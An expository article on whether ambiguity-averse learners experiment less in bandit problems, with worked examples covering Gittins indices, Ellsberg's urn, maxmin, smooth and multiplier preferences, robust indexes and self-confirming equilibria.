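# Do ambiguity-averse learners experiment less?

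## Bandit problems, ambiguity and models of a cautious learner

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options in which the learner sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Statisticians call the options arms, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". A doctor who treats one patient after another with one of several drugs faces a bandit problem, since each treatment affects the current patient and also gives a little evidence about how well the drug works. A learner experiments, or explores, when it chooses an arm partly to learn from its payoff.

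Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over otherwise comparable options with unknown ones. A learner can learn most from the arms it knows least about, but an ambiguity-averse learner also likes those arms least. It may therefore value information highly and still avoid the action that would provide it. Whether it experiments less than other learners depends on how it ranks uncertain options and how it plans ahead, and economists have more than one model of each.

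### What information is worth

Information has value to a decision maker only if it can change a later choice. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) illustrates this with a search problem that goes back to the economist Martin Weitzman. A searcher has a reward of 10 in hand. She can keep it, or pay 1 to open a box that holds either 14 or nothing, with equal probability. On its own the box is worth 7 − 1 = 6, less than the 10 she has. But if the box is empty she still has the 10, so opening it is worth ½ · 14 + ½ · 10 − 1 = 11. The gain comes entirely from the case where she finds 14 and takes it instead of the 10. If she already had 14 or more, nothing in the box could change her final choice, and she would lose the fee by opening it.

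In a bandit problem, the learner gives up payoff to get information. Suppose the learner knows the payoff distribution of one arm, the safe arm, but not that of another, which looks slightly worse on average. Trying the unknown arm lowers today's expected payoff by the difference. If it does well, the learner can stay with it for many periods, and if it does badly, the learner can return to the safe arm after a small loss. Trying the unknown arm is therefore worth more when the learner gives more weight to the future. In the last period there is no later choice to improve, so a learner who maximizes expected payoff takes the arm with the higher expected payoff.

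### The Gittins index

The Gittins index is a single number that reflects both an arm's payoff and the information it provides. It is the sure payoff per period that a learner would find exactly as good as the arm with the right to abandon it. The box above has an index of 12 because, for a learner who already has 12, an even chance of gaining 2 more exactly covers the fee of 1.

Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, gives the general formula. Let $x$ be the learner's current information about an arm, $r(x_t)$ the expected payoff of playing it when the information is $x_t$, and $\delta$ a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that a payoff $t$ periods away counts $\delta^t$ as much as one today. Then

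$$G(x)=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\delta^t r(x_t)\mid x_0=x\right]}{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\delta^t\mid x_0=x\right]}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a stopping time, a rule for when to abandon the arm based only on what the learner has seen by then. The numerator is the discounted payoff up to that moment and the denominator is the discounted time, so the ratio is an average payoff per period. The index is the best average that any stopping rule can achieve. The rule "play once and stop" gives the expected payoff of the next play, so the index never falls below that payoff. Any excess is the learner's gain from being able to respond to what it sees. The index of a safe arm equals its expected payoff.

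Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, computes the index by setting the unknown arm against a safe arm that pays $\lambda$ every period. For an arm that pays 1 or 0, let $m$ be the learner's current estimate of the chance of a 1. The value of the unknown arm relative to the safe one is

$$V=\max\left\{m-\lambda+\delta\left[m\,V_{\text{success}}+(1-m)\,V_{\text{failure}}\right],\;0\right\},$$

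where the two inner values are those after one more success or one more failure. The index is the smallest $\lambda$ for which $V$ is zero. The zero in the formula rests on a fact that matters for everything that follows. The safe arm teaches nothing, so a learner who once prefers it has the same beliefs in the next period and prefers it again, and it never goes back.

The index can reverse the ranking by expected payoff. In one of Weber's examples, with a discount factor of 0.9, an arm with 2 successes and 3 failures has an index of 0.5163, and an arm with 6 successes and 7 failures has an index of 0.5156. The learner should play the first arm despite its worse record, because with fewer trials there is more chance that its success rate is much higher than its record suggests.

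In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins proved that always playing the arm with the highest index maximizes expected discounted payoff. Gittins's theorem requires independent arms that change only when played, an infinite horizon and a constant discount factor. It reduces one problem with many arms to many problems with one arm each.

Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, gives an intuitive proof that always playing the arm with the highest Gittins index maximizes the expected discounted payoff. In the proof, a gambler pays a charge for each play. An arm's fair charge, which equals its index, is the most he would pay per play if he could stop at any time. Whenever an arm's prospects worsen so much that he would stop playing it, the casino lowers that arm's charge to the new fair level. The gambler can at best break even in expectation, so no policy can have an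 expected payoff greater than its expected charges. Each arm's charges never rise and do not depend on when he plays the other arms, so their discounted sum is greatest when the highest charges come first. Always playing the arm with the highest index puts the charges in that order and makes the gambler break even, so its expected payoff equals this maximum.

Scully and Terenin call the theorem "rather fragile" because optimality often fails when the assumptions are loosened, for instance when the arms' payoffs are correlated. The assumption that matters most here is that the learner cares only about expected payoff. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022), in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, point out that the classical results assume this and so leave no room for aversion to uncertainty. They were struck by the contrast between theories of cautious choice and both the Gittins index and upper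 confidence bound algorithms, which play the arm whose payoff could plausibly be highest.

### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) made the case for treating unknown probabilities separately from known ones. EconPort, a teaching site for economics experiments, presents a version of his example in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of the next ball pays $100. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

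No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely than black, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is more likely than red, since yellow is in both bets. In both pairs, people choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow". Economists call uncertainty about the urn's composition "ambiguity" and use "risk" only for a draw from an urn whose composition is known.

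### Three criteria

An ambiguity-neutral learner uses a single prior to average over the possible compositions and maximizes expected utility. Suppose it considers three models of the urn equally likely: the 60 balls are 40 yellow and 20 black, 30 of each, or 20 yellow and 40 black. To make the arithmetic starker, Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, use an urn in which yellow makes up two thirds, one third or none of all the balls.

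A bet on yellow pays 1 with probability 2/3, 1/3 or 0, depending on which of those models is true. If the models are equally likely, the average probability is 1/3, the same as for a bet on red, so the neutral learner is indifferent between them. An ambiguity-averse learner prefers red, and economists have several formulas for how strong that preference is. In the formulas below, $R(a,\theta)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ if model $\theta$ is true.

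Maxmin expected utility, the criterion of Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, replaces the single prior with a set $C$ of priors and ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over the set:

$$V(a)=\min_{\mu\in C}\sum_\theta \mu(\theta)R(a,\theta).$$

If $C$ contains every prior over the three models, the bet on yellow is worth 0. If it contains only priors that give each model a probability of at least 1/6, the bet is worth 1/6. The bet on red is worth 1/3 in both cases. Only the set changes, and the usual interpretation is that a larger set means more perceived ambiguity. The learner's attitude to ambiguity stays fixed, since the learner always uses the worst prior in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts this rule with a stricter one, under which one action counts as better only if it is better under every prior in the set. The stricter rule leaves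 many pairs of actions unranked, whereas the minimum ranks them all.

The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, keeps a single prior $\mu$ over models and averages a concave function $\phi$ of each model's expected utility:

$$V(a)=\phi^{-1}\left(\sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,\phi\big(R(a,\theta)\big)\right).$$

The prior represents the perceived ambiguity and the curvature of $\phi$ represents the learner's attitude to it, so one can change either without changing the other. If $\phi$ is linear, the learner is ambiguity-neutral. With $\phi(u)=-e^{-\lambda u}$, a larger $\lambda$ means more aversion. The bet on yellow is worth about 0.297 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.106 at $\lambda=10$. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the value falls to 0, the lowest expected utility among the models the learner thinks possible.

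Multiplier preferences came into economics from control engineering, chiefly through Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent. The learner has a reference prior $\mu$ that it does not fully trust. It imagines an opponent who replaces $\mu$ with a worse distribution $\nu$ and pays a cost for the distortion:

$$V(a)=\min_{\nu}\left\{\sum_\theta \nu(\theta)R(a,\theta)+\kappa\sum_\theta \nu(\theta)\log\frac{\nu(\theta)}{\mu(\theta)}\right\}.$$

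The second sum, the relative entropy, is zero when $\nu=\mu$ and grows as the two move apart. With the reference prior $\mu$ held fixed, a low $\kappa$ lets the opponent distort the probabilities a great deal and makes the learner cautious, while a very high $\kappa$ makes the learner effectively neutral. Solving the minimization yields $-\kappa\log\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)e^{-R(a,\theta)/\kappa}$, which is the smooth model with $\lambda=1/\kappa$. At $\kappa=0.1$ the opponent raises the probability of the model without yellow balls from 1/3 to about 0.96, and the bet on yellow is again worth 0.106. Choices alone cannot settle whether $\kappa$ measures an attitude or the learner's distrust of its model. In some applications the opponent also distorts the payoff probabilities within a model, which makes the learner more cautious about ordinary risk too.

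### Updating and changes of plan

A learner with a single prior updates it by Bayes' rule, which reweights each model in proportion to how well it predicted the data. A learner with a set of priors needs a way to update the whole set, and one rule, full Bayesian updating, applies Bayes' rule to every prior in it. Epstein and Schneider (2007) proposed a more general model in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, in which confidence changes along with beliefs, because they considered the standard Bayesian learner implausibly ambitious about what it can learn in a complicated environment.

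Full Bayesian updating can make a maxmin learner reverse its own plan. Take Ellsberg's urn and a learner whose set of priors covers every split of the 60 black and yellow balls. It chooses "black or yellow", which is known to win with probability 2/3, over "red or yellow", which could win with probability as low as 1/3. After the draw, but before the payout, someone tells the learner whether the ball is yellow and allows it to switch. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, the updated chance of red lies between 1/3 and 1, and the updated chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the learner switches to "red or yellow" in the only case where the choice of bet matters, and it could have foreseen this from the start.

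The reversal happens because the yellow balls hedge the black ones. Fewer black balls means more yellow ones, so a bet on "black or yellow" has a known chance of winning. Learning that the ball is not yellow removes this hedge.

One response is to restrict the set of priors. In a 2003 paper, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider called a set rectangular if it contains every combination of one prior's probabilities for the next piece of news with another prior's probabilities for what follows. With such a set, the lowest value of a whole plan equals the value found by working backwards and taking the lowest value at each stage, so the learner's later choices agree with its plan. In the urn, however, a rectangular set must combine "certainly not yellow", from the prior without yellow balls, with "certainly red if not yellow", from the prior without black balls. Under that combination a bet on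 "black or yellow" never wins, although the learner knows that those colours make up two thirds of the urn. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original priors lets the chance of red range from 1/9 to 1. The learner becomes consistent but loses something it knew, and in this case it also loses the preference that Ellsberg described.

The other response leaves preferences alone and assumes a sophisticated planner, who foresees its own reversals and plans around them. Battigalli and colleagues illustrate this with a smooth learner at $\lambda=10$. In the colours used here, red again makes up one third of the urn, and yellow makes up 5/12 or 1/4 with equal probability. In the first of two periods, the learner can bet on red and pay a small fee to see which colour comes up. Before the draw, its preferred plan is to pay the fee, then bet on yellow if yellow comes up and on red otherwise.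 The second-period bet under this plan is worth 0.3364, slightly more than the 1/3 from always betting on red.

But after seeing yellow, the learner assigns probability 5/8 to the model with more yellow balls and values a bet on yellow at only 0.3207, so it would bet on red after all. A sophisticated planner foresees that it will not act on the information, so it does not buy it. An ambiguity-neutral learner with the same prior would then value the bet on yellow at about 0.354 and carry out the plan.

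A strategy is sophisticated if the learner would never gain by changing its present action, given what it expects to do later. With a finite number of periods, this means planning backwards from the end. Battigalli and colleagues prove that such a strategy exists for every prior in their model, even with an infinite horizon. A learner that can commit to a plan in advance could do better by its initial preferences, so a result about experimentation may depend on whether the model allows commitment.

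The Gittins theorem can also fail when the learner is cautious. Several authors have defined a robust index, in which an opponent picks the worst probabilities for an arm from a given range. This index gives the best choice when there is one unknown arm and a constant alternative, but it can fail when there are several unknown arms. Cohen and Treetanthiploet explain that the opponent may then choose the probabilities for one arm based on the state of the others, which makes the arms depend on each other, so the problem no longer splits into a separate problem for each arm. They recover a version of the theorem only by relaxing the definition of optimality.

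### The running example and the benchmark

An example with a single unknown arm avoids that difficulty. A safe arm pays 0.5 each period. The unknown arm is permanently either good or bad. It pays 1 with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and otherwise pays 0. On average, a good arm therefore pays 0.3 more per period than the safe arm, and a bad arm pays 0.3 less.

If the learner believes that the arm is good with probability $p$, the next play has an expected payoff of $0.2+0.6p$, which equals the safe payoff at $p=0.5$. Each success multiplies the odds that the arm is good by 4, and each failure divides them by 4, so past plays affect the belief only through the number of successes minus the number of failures. Starting from $p=0.5$, one success raises the belief to 0.8 and the expected payoff to 0.68, while one failure instead lowers them to 0.2 and 0.32.

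This example involves ambiguity unless the learner knows the probability $p$ that the arm is good, as it would if it knew that a fair coin had decided. A maxmin learner without that knowledge might hold every $p$ from 0.3 to 0.7. Under full Bayesian updating, that range moves to roughly 0.63 to 0.90 after a success and 0.10 to 0.37 after a failure. A smooth learner would have a single $p$ and a concave $\phi$, and a multiplier learner would have a reference $p$ and a penalty $\kappa$.

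The benchmark for "experiments less" is an ambiguity-neutral learner with a stated prior and the same discount factor. We can measure experimentation by the number of times a learner tries the unknown arm before giving it up, or by the highest safe payoff it would forgo to try the arm once more. Both measures differ from regret, the gap between what the best option would have earned and what the learner earned, because a learner who never tries a bad arm has no regret even though it hasn't experimented with that arm.

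The natural benchmark for a smooth or multiplier learner is an ambiguity-neutral learner with the same prior. A maxmin learner has no single prior, so its benchmark is harder to choose. Compared with a neutral learner with $p=0.5$, the maxmin learner with the range from 0.3 to 0.7 looks cautious from the first play, because its worst-case payoff is 0.38. A neutral learner with $p=0.3$ also expects 0.38, so any remaining difference between those two must come from how the worst case shifts as evidence arrives.

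## How ambiguity lowers the value of trying an unknown option

In the running example, the safe arm earns a total of 1.00 over two periods without discounting. A learner who tries the unknown arm first can stay with it after a success and return to the safe arm after a failure. An ambiguity-neutral learner with $p=0.5$ expects 0.5 from the first play. Half the time that play succeeds, and the learner then expects 0.68 from a second play. After a failure, the learner takes the safe 0.5. The plan is therefore worth 0.5 + ½ · 0.68 + ½ · 0.5 = 1.09, so the learner tries the unknown arm even though both arms have the same expected payoff in the first period.

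The plan earns 1.54 on average if the arm is good and 0.64 if it is bad, so its value is $0.64+0.9p$, where $p$ is the probability that the arm is good. A maxmin learner whose priors range from 0.3 to 0.7 uses the lowest value in that range, which is 0.91 at $p=0.3$. This is less than 1.00, so the learner takes the safe arm. The value of 1.27 at $p=0.7$ doesn't affect its choice.

The plan breaks even at $p=0.4$. A neutral learner with $p=0.45$ would try the unknown arm even though the arm's expected payoff on the first play, 0.47, is below the safe payoff. The maxmin learner also values what it could learn, but its worst prior is too low for that information to make up for the expected loss on the first play.

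### A longer horizon

Suppose instead that there are six periods. The learner tries the unknown arm once, then keeps it for the other five only if the first try succeeds. This plan earns 4.5 on average if the arm is good and 2.4 if it is bad. Under the worst prior, the plan is worth 0.3 · 4.5 + 0.7 · 2.4 = 3.03, compared with 3.00 for the safe arm, so the maxmin learner now tries the unknown arm.

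The learner can do better by responding to later failures too. If it leaves when a failure cancels its early success and few periods remain, a trial is worthwhile with only four periods (2.008 against 2.00). Over six periods, the best plan is worth about 3.11 under the worst prior. The lowest $p$ that justifies a trial falls from 0.5 with one period left to 0.4 with two, 0.34 with three, 0.29 with four and 0.23 with six.

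Patience can lead the learner to try the arm only if every prior in the set leaves some chance that the arm is good. If the set includes $p=0$, the worst case is an arm that is certainly bad and loses 0.3 per play on average, so the learner declines the unknown arm however long the horizon.

### Ambiguity aversion or pessimism?

In this example, the maxmin learner makes exactly the same choices as a Bayesian with $p=0.3$. For any plan over $T$ periods, let $N_G$ and $N_B$ be the expected number of times the learner plays the unknown arm if it is good and if it is bad. Each play gains or loses 0.3 on average, so the plan is worth

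$$0.5\,T+0.3\left[p\,N_G-(1-p)\,N_B\right].$$

This value never falls as $p$ rises, so the lowest prior is the worst one for every plan. Bayes' rule preserves the order of the priors, so the lowest stays lowest whatever the learner sees. Unlike with Ellsberg's urn, the learner therefore never wants to reverse its plan. An observer could not tell from its choices between these two arms that it had a set of priors.

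Ambiguity aversion therefore reduces experimentation relative to a neutral learner with $p=0.5$, but not relative to one with $p=0.3$. Whether the maxmin learner experiments too little depends on how many such arms are actually good. Declining the two-period trial lowers the average payoff by 0.09 if half of them are good, but raises it by 0.09 if only 30% are.

The two learners behave differently when offered a mirror-image arm, which succeeds with probability 0.2 if the original arm is good and 0.8 if the original is bad. The Bayesian with $p=0.3$ thinks the mirror arm is probably the better of the two, values a two-period trial of it at 1.27, and accepts. For the maxmin learner, the worst prior is now $p=0.7$, which makes the trial worth 0.91, so it declines this arm as well. No single prior can explain both refusals, because a Bayesian would need $p$ below 0.4 to decline the original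 arm and above 0.6 to decline the mirror arm.

Ambiguity aversion also predicts that learners will be less willing to try an arm the less they know about it. If the range of priors around 0.5 widens, the worst prior falls, which makes the arm less attractive. Pessimism alone doesn't predict this, because a Bayesian may have a low prior for reasons unrelated to how much they know.

The smooth model gives a further reason to distinguish the two, because the degree of pessimism that would mimic a smooth learner changes with the problem. Consider a smooth learner with $p=0.5$ and $\phi(u)=-e^{-\lambda u}$ at $\lambda=1$, where $\phi$ applies to the total payoff expected from each type of arm. This learner values a single play of the unknown arm at 0.456, as a Bayesian with $p=0.426$ would. That Bayesian values the two-period trial at 1.02 and would accept it, but the smooth learner values it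 at 0.992 and declines. The gap between the good and bad cases is wider over two periods, and the concave $\phi$ penalizes a wider gap more heavily.

### More ambiguity and more risk

Uncertainty about an arm can grow in two ways, which have opposite effects on the learner's willingness to try it. The table below gives the highest safe payoff per period that a learner would give up to try the unknown arm first when two periods remain, a two-period counterpart of the Gittins index.

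| Success rate if good / if bad | Chance $p$ that the arm is good | Expected payoff of next play (lowest, if $p$ is a range) | Highest safe payoff forgone |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.507 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.560 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.435 |

In the first three rows, the learner knows $p$, and the gap between a good and a bad arm widens. The expected payoff stays at 0.5, but the arm becomes more attractive because the learner can keep a very good arm and drop a very bad one. In the last two rows, the success rates are those of the running example and the range of priors widens, which makes the arm less attractive to the maxmin learner.

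The difference between the last two columns is the learner's premium for information. In the running example it is 0.060 at $p=0.5$, 0.060 for the narrower range of priors and 0.055 for the wider one. Ambiguity therefore barely changes this premium. The learner turns the arm down because the worst prior makes the play itself look much less profitable.

Li (2019), in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, studies these effects for a maxmin learner in the classic bandit problem. When there is one unknown arm and a safe one, the optimal plan is a switching strategy, which Li characterizes with a multiple-priors version of the Gittins index. Chen and Urgun (2026), in *Schedules and Prioritization*, write an index of this kind as

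$$G(x)=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\;\inf_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\frac{E_P\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\delta^t r(x_t)\right]}{E_P\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\delta^t\right]}.$$

This is the ordinary Gittins formula with one extra step. For each stopping rule $\tau$, the learner finds the lowest average payoff per period over a set $\mathcal P$ of probability laws for the arm, then chooses the rule with the highest minimum.

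Li finds that the incentive to try an option falls with the ambiguity of that option and rises with the ambiguity of the others. A doctor who hesitates to use a new drug when a well-understood one is available may become more willing to try it if the evidence for the old drug comes into doubt. Li suggests that ambiguity might explain why people experiment too little with new technologies and consumer products. This explanation works best where people understand the existing product much better than the new one, because ambiguity about the existing product increases the incentive to try the new one.

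Li also compares the multiple-priors index with the ordinary index for each prior in the set. The multiple-priors index is never higher than the lowest of these single-prior indexes. In the running example the two are equal, because $p=0.3$ is the worst prior at every stage. Li gives an example in which the multiple-priors index is strictly lower, and conditions under which the two are equal.

A different example shows one way a gap can arise. An arm pays nothing on its first play but shows a red or a blue light, with equal probability. Under one prior, the arm pays 1 in every later period if the light was red and nothing if it was blue. Under a second prior, it pays 1 in every later period if the light was blue and nothing if it was red. The learner's set of priors contains these two and every mixture of them.

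Every prior in this set gives the arm a one-half chance of paying 1 from the second play on. A Bayesian with any of these priors can play twice and leave if the second play pays nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, this plan earns an average of 0.756 per period, so no single-prior index is lower than that. But a maxmin learner who works backwards and takes the worst case at each stage expects nothing after either red or blue, because whichever colour appears may be the bad one. This learner therefore gives the arm an index of 0. Even the most pessimistic prior in the set can't produce an index that low, because a Bayesian would have to believe that the arm never pays, which every prior in the set rules out.

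### An opponent in continuous time

Pourbabaee (2021), in *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, uses multiplier preferences to calculate how much ambiguity aversion raises the threshold for trying an unknown arm. The safe arm pays a steady rate $r$. The unknown arm pays at an average rate $\theta_G$ if it is good and $\theta_B$ if it is bad, with $\theta_B\le r\le\theta_G$, and random noise of size $\sigma$ obscures that rate. The learner has a single belief $p$ that the arm is good, but distrusts its model of the noise and imagines an opponent who can shift the noise up or down, subject to a penalty governed by $\kappa$ in the multiplier formula.

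The opponent's choice affects both the current payoff and what the learner infers from it. Pourbabaee illustrates this with a two-period example in which the safe arm pays 1, the unknown arm pays 0 or 2 on average, and the noise has a mean of either −0.5 or 0.5. A mean of −0.5 lowers today's payoff, but it also leads the learner to think better of the arm after any given payoff, because the learner assumes the noise pulled that payoff down. In the last period only the payoff matters, so the learner plans for −0.5 and takes the unknown arm only if $2p-0.5>1$, where $p$ is the learner's probability that the arm pays 2 on average. This requires $p$ to be above 0.75, while a neutral learner who put the mean of the noise at zero would need $p$ above 0.5.

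In the continuous-time model the opponent can choose any shift $h$. While the learner uses the unknown arm, the opponent minimizes $\sigma h+\frac{\kappa}{2\rho}h^2$, where $\rho$ is the discount rate. The first term is the effect on the payoff and the second is the cost of the distortion. The minimum is at $h=-\sigma\rho/\kappa$ and equals $-c$, where

$$c=\frac{\sigma^2\rho}{2\kappa}.$$

The learner can work out this shift and correct for it when updating its belief, so the distortion does not slow its learning. Its only effect is to lower the payoff from using the unknown arm by a constant $c$ per unit of time, whatever the learner believes about the arm.

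The best strategy is to use the unknown arm when $p$ is above a threshold $\bar p$ and the safe arm when it is below. Pourbabaee derives the threshold

$$\bar p=\frac{(k-1)\,\eta}{k-\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{r+c-\theta_B}{\theta_G-\theta_B},\qquad k=\frac12\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{8\rho\sigma^2}{(\theta_G-\theta_B)^2}}\right),$$

which holds when $\eta<1$. Here $\eta$ is the belief at which the unknown arm, after the charge $c$, pays as much as the safe arm today. The number $k$ captures impatience and the difficulty of learning, and a larger $k$ brings the threshold closer to $\eta$. Since $\eta<1$, the threshold is always below $\eta$, because the learner accepts some current loss for information. (Pourbabaee describes $\eta$ as a lower bound on the threshold, but the formula makes it an upper bound.)

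More ambiguity aversion means a smaller $\kappa$, which raises $c$, $\eta$ and the threshold. With the values from one of Pourbabaee's figures ($r=0.2$, $\theta_B=0$, $\theta_G=1$, $\rho=0.9$, $\sigma=0.4$ and $\kappa=0.14$), the formula gives a threshold of about 0.32. As $\kappa$ grows without limit and the learner becomes neutral, the threshold falls to about 0.045. Even a neutral learner who ignored the value of information would switch at 0.2, a lower threshold than the ambiguity-averse learner's. Pourbabaee also finds that the threshold rises when an expert provides free information about the arm.

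The charge $c$ never falls with experience, because the learner keeps distrusting the noise however much it learns about $\theta$. With the same values and $\kappa$ below 0.09, the learner would refuse the unknown arm even if it were certain that the arm was good, with an average reward of 1 against the safe arm's 0.2. The model therefore describes reluctance to use an arm as much as reluctance to learn about it. An ambiguity-neutral learner whose safe arm yielded $r+c$ would have the same threshold.

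### Several unknown arms

*Robust control of the multi-armed bandit problem* (Caro and Das Gupta, 2022) and *Robust Multiarmed Bandit Problems* (Kim and Lim, 2016) both study a learner who has several unknown arms and plans against an opponent. According to Pourbabaee, Caro and Das Gupta limit the relative entropy of the opponent's distortion in each period, while Kim and Lim penalize the opponent for it.

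Kim and Lim show that arms that are independent in the learner's own model become dependent under the opponent's best response, so index rules are not optimal. The opponent tries to lower the learner's total payoff, so the most harmful distortion of one arm can depend on what the learner could do with the others.

This happens in the following example, where the discount factor is 0.9. Arm A gives a reward of 0 on its first play. The opponent then chooses whether it will give 1 on every later play, or 3 on the next play and nothing after that. Arm B is known to give 0.95 once and nothing afterwards.

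An index measures payoff per period, so the worst case for arm A's index is a payment of 1 on every later play. That case averages 0.90 per period, including the first play, while the other case averages 1.42. Arm A therefore has an index of 0.90 and arm B an index of 0.95, so an index rule plays B first. But when these are the only two arms, the opponent lowers the learner's total payoff more by choosing the single payment of 3, because 1 on every later play adds up to much more. In that case, playing B first gives the learner 0.95 + 0.9 · 0.9 · 3 = 3.38, while playing A first, then taking the 3, then playing B gives 0.9 · (3 + 0.9 · 0.95) = 3.47. The maxmin learner should therefore start with the ambiguous arm, even though its index is lower.

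An index may still be a useful approximation. Kim and Lim propose a robust Gittins index and derive bounds on its performance. They test it on a webpage design problem in simulations where the learner's model is wrong. The robust index earns more than the classical one, and its results vary much less across simulations.

Other authors prove index theorems under different assumptions. Li generalizes the Gittins theorem to several arms for a maxmin learner with a rectangular set of priors, in which each prior describes independent and identically distributed shocks. The payoffs of arm A do not fit that description, so the example does not contradict Li's theorem. Cohen and Treetanthiploet's theorem uses a relaxed definition of optimality, so it is also compatible with index rules failing under the usual definition.

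In a June 2026 preprint, Chen and Urgun claim a broader index theorem. They start with a person's preferences over how a single project might unfold and ask which axioms make those preferences equivalent to a stopping problem. They then require that only one project advance at a time, which turns a collection of projects into a bandit problem.

Their main additional axiom, which concerns compensation, requires that two equally good ways of starting a project remain equally good when the same continuation follows both. Under their other axioms, this means that adding a fixed amount to every possible future value raises the value of the prospect by the same amount. The learner can then express the value of time as a single amount per period, as an index requires. Expected utility, maxmin expected utility and multiplier preferences all satisfy the condition.

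Chen and Urgun argue that index rules still work if ambiguity stays within each project and no opponent chooses a joint description of all of them. Their theorem covers maxmin preferences as a special case. But the index rule fails in the example with arms A and B, which appears to meet their conditions because only arm A is ambiguous. Under the equation they use for the value of the whole problem, the opponent judges what happens to arm A by its effect on the total value, including whatever arm B still offers.

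The problem seems to be in the last step of their proof. They use a price for time to calculate an upper bound on the learner's total payoff, and argue that the index rule reaches it. In the example, a price of 0.92 lies between the two indexes and gives a bound of 9.23, but the best plan earns only 3.47. Their proof sets a new price after each move, so reaching the bound in one step's comparison does not ensure that the policy reaches it overall. At least for maxmin preferences, the theorem seems to need a further condition.

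## How a cautious learner can settle on the wrong option for good

In the running example, a learner who returns to the safe arm never leaves it again, because playing it gives no new information. If the unknown arm is good, the learner loses an average of 0.3 per period forever. Even an ambiguity-neutral learner runs this risk.

Suppose the horizon is infinite, the discount factor is 0.9, and the learner plays the unknown arm until failures outnumber successes by one. This spell takes up about 79% of the discounted future if the arm is good and 15% if it is bad. The gains and losses balance when 0.79p = 0.15(1 − p), so the arm is worth playing as long as $p$ is above about 0.16. For a neutral learner who starts at $p=0.5$, $p$ falls to 0.2 when failures lead by one and to 0.06 when they lead by two, at which point the learner stops playing the arm.

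A good arm succeeds four times as often as it fails, so the chance that failures ever lead by one is 1/4, and by two, 1/16. The neutral learner quits when failures lead by two, so it abandons a good arm about 6% of the time. A maxmin learner with priors from 0.3 to 0.7 acts on the lowest. That prior drops to 0.10 when failures lead by one, and the learner then quits, so it abandons a good arm 25% of the time. If its priors range from 0.1 to 0.9, it never tries the arm.

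### Self-confirming equilibrium

Economists describe such a resting point as a self-confirming equilibrium. It consists of an action $a^*$, a belief $\mu^*$ over models and the true model $\bar\theta$, and Battigalli and colleagues define it by two conditions:

1. Every model that $\mu^*$ treats as possible predicts the same distribution of outcomes from $a^*$ as the true model does.
2. Given $\mu^*$ and the learner's attitude to ambiguity, no other action has a higher value for a single period.

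The first condition applies only to the action the learner takes. The learner's models may give different predictions for every other action, since it never sees what those actions would have produced.

In the running example, both models predict that the safe arm pays 0.5, and it does. If the learner thinks that the unknown arm is probably bad, the safe arm is also its best choice, so both conditions hold even when the unknown arm is good. The learner is then in a certainty trap. If it kept playing the unknown arm instead, it would see successes 80% of the time and learn that the arm is good.

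In this setting, a Nash equilibrium action is one that is best under the true model. Every such action is also self-confirming for a learner who knows the true model, but a self-confirming action may not be best.

### Why ambiguity aversion adds equilibria

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, proved that the set of self-confirming equilibria expands as ambiguity aversion increases. An agent who keeps playing the same strategy in a stable environment learns that strategy's payoff distribution, but not those of untried strategies. They call the result a kind of "status quo bias".

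In equilibrium, the chosen action $a^*$ has the same expected utility $r^*$ under every model that the learner considers possible. Its value in the smooth model is therefore $\phi^{-1}(\phi(r^*))=r^*$, whatever the shape of $\phi$. An alternative whose expected utility varies across models loses value as $\phi$ becomes more concave. So if one learner prefers $a^*$ to every alternative, a more ambiguity-averse learner with the same belief does too. But the more averse learner may also keep an action that the less averse one would leave.

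Suppose a learner can choose the original arm, its mirror image or a safe arm that pays 0.45. Whatever a neutral learner believes, it expects at least 0.5 from one of the two unknown arms, so choosing the safe arm is never an equilibrium for it. A smooth learner with $p=0.5$ and an aversion of $\lambda=2$ values each unknown arm at 0.415, so it prefers the safe arm. If it considers only the current period, it keeps choosing the safe arm and never discovers which unknown arm succeeds 80% of the time. The example requires the learner to pick a single arm. If it could toss a coin to choose between the two unknown arms, it would expect 0.5 under either model and face no ambiguity.

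More equilibria make it harder to predict where a learner will end up. But in the 2017 version of their later article, Battigalli and colleagues point out that greater ambiguity aversion also makes long-run behaviour more stable, because it can only make deviations from a tested action less attractive.

### How learning leads to an equilibrium

The 2015 theorem describes which resting points exist but does not show that a learner who experiments will reach one. In 2019, Battigalli and colleagues showed this for a single learner with smooth ambiguity preferences. They assume that the learner discounts the future, updates by Bayes' rule and is a sophisticated planner. They also assume that it has finitely many actions and models, that it observes its payoffs, and that its actions do not affect the process that generates those payoffs.

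Their Proposition 3 shows that actions and beliefs then converge to a self-confirming equilibrium with probability one. The one further assumption is that, from some period on, at least one of the learner's models matches the truth about everything the learner's strategy will let it observe. The true model need not be among those the learner considers.

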